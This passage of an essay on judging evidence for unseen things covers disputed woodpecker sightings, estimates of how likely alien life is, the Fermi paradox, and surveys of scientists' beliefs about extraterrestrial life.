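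Disputed sightings are harder to handle. In 2005 a team reported in *Science* that an ivory-billed woodpecker was alive in Arkansas, based partly on a short, blurred video. Critics thought the video showed a pileated woodpecker, a common species. If the team was right, the ivory-billed woodpecker survived until at least 2004, however small p was. The US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed declaring the species extinct in 2021, but left the woodpecker out when it removed 21 other species from the endangered list in 2023. There are similar doubts about the Caribbean monk seal, which the Society for Marine Mammalogy lists as extinct. Coleman quotes a summary of interviews in which fishermen reported seeing one in the mid-1990s, more than 40 years after its probable extinction.

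Solow's test gives no evidence about whether a sea serpent exists if nobody has reliably recorded one. With no accepted sightings, n = 0 and p = 1 however long people have searched. Failed searches count as evidence against the animal only if we can estimate how likely they were to find it if it existed.

### The argument from the number of planets

The expected number of inhabited planets in our galaxy is the number of planets multiplied by the chance that a given one has life. *Do aliens exist?* by Vickers, Taylor and McMahon puts the number of planets at about 100 billion, but nobody knows the chance that a given one has life. If it is one in a billion, we should expect about 100 inhabited planets. If it is one in 100 trillion, there is only about one chance in 1,000 that any planet besides Earth has life. So Earth could be the only inhabited planet in the galaxy, even though that can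 seem incredible when there are so many planets.

Counting more galaxies doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the observable universe has 10^22 planets. If the chance of life on each is 10^−25, the chance that any planet besides Earth has life is again about one in 1,000. With that many planets, we can call alien life probable only if we can show that the chance of life on each is at least about 10^−22.

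Earth is little help in estimating how common life is, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life. We would see life around us whether it was on every planet or only on this one. A collector who could report only the traps that had caught something would have the same problem. Earth does show that the chance of life on a planet is above zero. If the universe has a finite number of planets, Earth also suggests that the chance isn't vastly smaller than one divided by that number, since otherwise life would be extremely unlikely to exist anywhere. But nobody knows how many planets there are beyond the observable universe.

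Some researchers think the date when life began is more informative. In 2002 the astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued that life started so soon after Earth became habitable that it probably arises on at least 13 per cent of similar planets more than a billion years old. The objection is that intelligent observers may need billions of years to evolve. If so, they could exist only on planets where life started early, and they would see an early start even if life hardly ever arose.

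In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), the astronomer David Kipping takes our late arrival into account. Using a newer estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed about 4.2 billion years ago, he finds odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly rather than slowly under conditions like those on the early Earth. This is evidence about the missing probability, but it applies only to planets with those conditions, and we don't know how many have them.

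### Why the average can mislead

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that the universe contains many civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that the expectation comes from replacing very uncertain quantities with single best guesses.

They illustrate this with a made-up galaxy of 100 billion stars, where a civilisation arises only if nine separate conditions are met. If each condition has a probability of exactly 0.1, the galaxy should have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10^43. If each probability could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely, the average is still 100, but the chance that there are none rises to about 21 per cent. This is because a few combinations of high values produce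 thousands of civilisations and keep the average up, while many other combinations produce none.

Using ranges meant to reflect current scientific uncertainty, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52 per cent chance that we are the only civilisation in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are the only one in the observable universe. These credences apply only to civilisations, and microbes could be much more common.

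The result depends heavily on how improbable the origin of life is allowed to be. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life arises a standard deviation of about 22 powers of ten. A simpler calculation for life of any kind shows why this matters. Suppose someone considers every power of ten equally likely for the chance of life on a planet, from some lowest value up to 1:

| Lowest value allowed | Chance that no other planet in the galaxy has life | Chance that no other planet in the observable universe has life |
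|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 10^−30 | 62% | 26% |
| 10^−100 | 89% | 78% |

No observation of other planets has fixed the lowest value, so the calculation is a good reason not to be confident that alien life exists, but a poor reason to be confident that it doesn't. The problem closely resembles that of Corbet's butterflies, where the answer also depended on possibilities too rare to show up in the data.

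The rule for failed searches also applies here. Suppose someone starts with a 52 per cent credence that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy. If our searches had only a 1 per cent chance of detecting any that existed, finding nothing should barely change that credence. If the searches had a 50 per cent chance, the credence should rise to 68 per cent.

### What scientists believe

Surveys show that most scientists nevertheless think alien life is likely. For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues emailed researchers in 2024 to ask whether they agreed that various kinds of alien life probably exist somewhere in the universe. Of the 521 astrobiologists who answered the question about basic life, 86.6 per cent agreed and fewer than 2 per cent disagreed. Agreement fell to 67.4 per cent for complex life and 58.2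 per cent for intelligent life. Agreement about basic life was similarly high, at 88.4 per cent, among 534 other scientists, who might be expected to have less of a stake in the existence of alien life.

Vickers and colleagues argue that these results justify at least "moderate confidence" in basic alien life. They borrow a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which confidence depends on how far experts agree and how good their evidence is. When an anonymous reviewer objected that the evidence is effectively zero, Vickers and colleagues replied that the reviewer was counting only direct evidence. They also asked four people at an astrobiology centre to rate the evidence, including indirect evidence, that alien life is likely. After discussing it for about 20 minutes, the four agreed on 7 out of 10.

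The reply is right that evidence can be indirect, as it is for undiscovered beetles. But Vickers, Taylor and McMahon cite the abundance of habitable environments and the non-zero chance of life arising. Abundant habitable environments mean there are many places where life could start, but a non-zero chance could still be extremely small. Agreement among experts doesn't help us estimate that chance unless they know something about it that other people don't. Four people's rating after a short discussion is a weak check on whether they do.

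The scientists have a better defence in the survey's wording, which covers life "somewhere in the universe", not just in our galaxy or within range of our telescopes. If the universe is infinite and similar conditions recur throughout it, any chance above zero of life arising under those conditions makes life elsewhere practically certain. This argument needs no estimate of the chance, but it does need an infinite universe. Even if it is right, the nearest alien microbe could be too far away for anyone ever to detect.

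Scientists are much more cautious about particular discoveries. In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues asked astrobiologists about two announcements from 2025. Only 6.6 per cent agreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star, where a team had reported possible signs of gases associated with life. The figure was 15.1 per cent for ancient life in the Cheyava Falls rock on Mars.

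Vickers and colleagues converted the answers into average credences of 28.4 per cent for K2-18b and 40.8 per cent for Mars. They counted every neutral answer as a credence of 50 per cent, which probably makes these averages too high, because some respondents may have been declining to speculate. Without the neutral answers, the averages would be about 20 and 35 per cent. Either way, most astrobiologists think that alien life probably exists somewhere but do not accept that anyone has found it, just as someone can believe that there are undiscovered whales and still doubt a report of a sea serpent.

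### How the cases compare with beetles

| Claim | Observed instances | Known discovery rate | A search able to find the thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered beetle species exist | Many species that people had previously missed | Yes, new ones turn up every year | Yes, though treetops and other places remain poorly searched |
| Undescribed whales or dolphins exist | Seven species named from 1999 to June 2024 | Yes, but from few cases, some of them splits | Partly, because some species rarely surface |
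| A long-necked sea serpent exists | None confirmed | No | Yes if it comes ashore, much less so if it never does |
| The ivory-billed woodpecker survives | Many, but the last undisputed evidence is decades old | Yes for past sightings, though the rate was falling | Yes, though a few birds in remote swamps could be missed |
| Life exists beyond Earth | None confirmed, and Earth is a biased sample | No | Only for a few places and certain kinds of life |

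The last row could change quickly if the Mars rock contained life that had started independently of life on Earth. Researchers would then know of two origins of life in one solar system, and their own existence would depend on only one of them. Extremely low values for the chance of life would become very hard to defend. But impacts can throw rocks from one planet to another, and microbes might survive the journey, so researchers would also have to show that the Martian life was not related to life on Earth.
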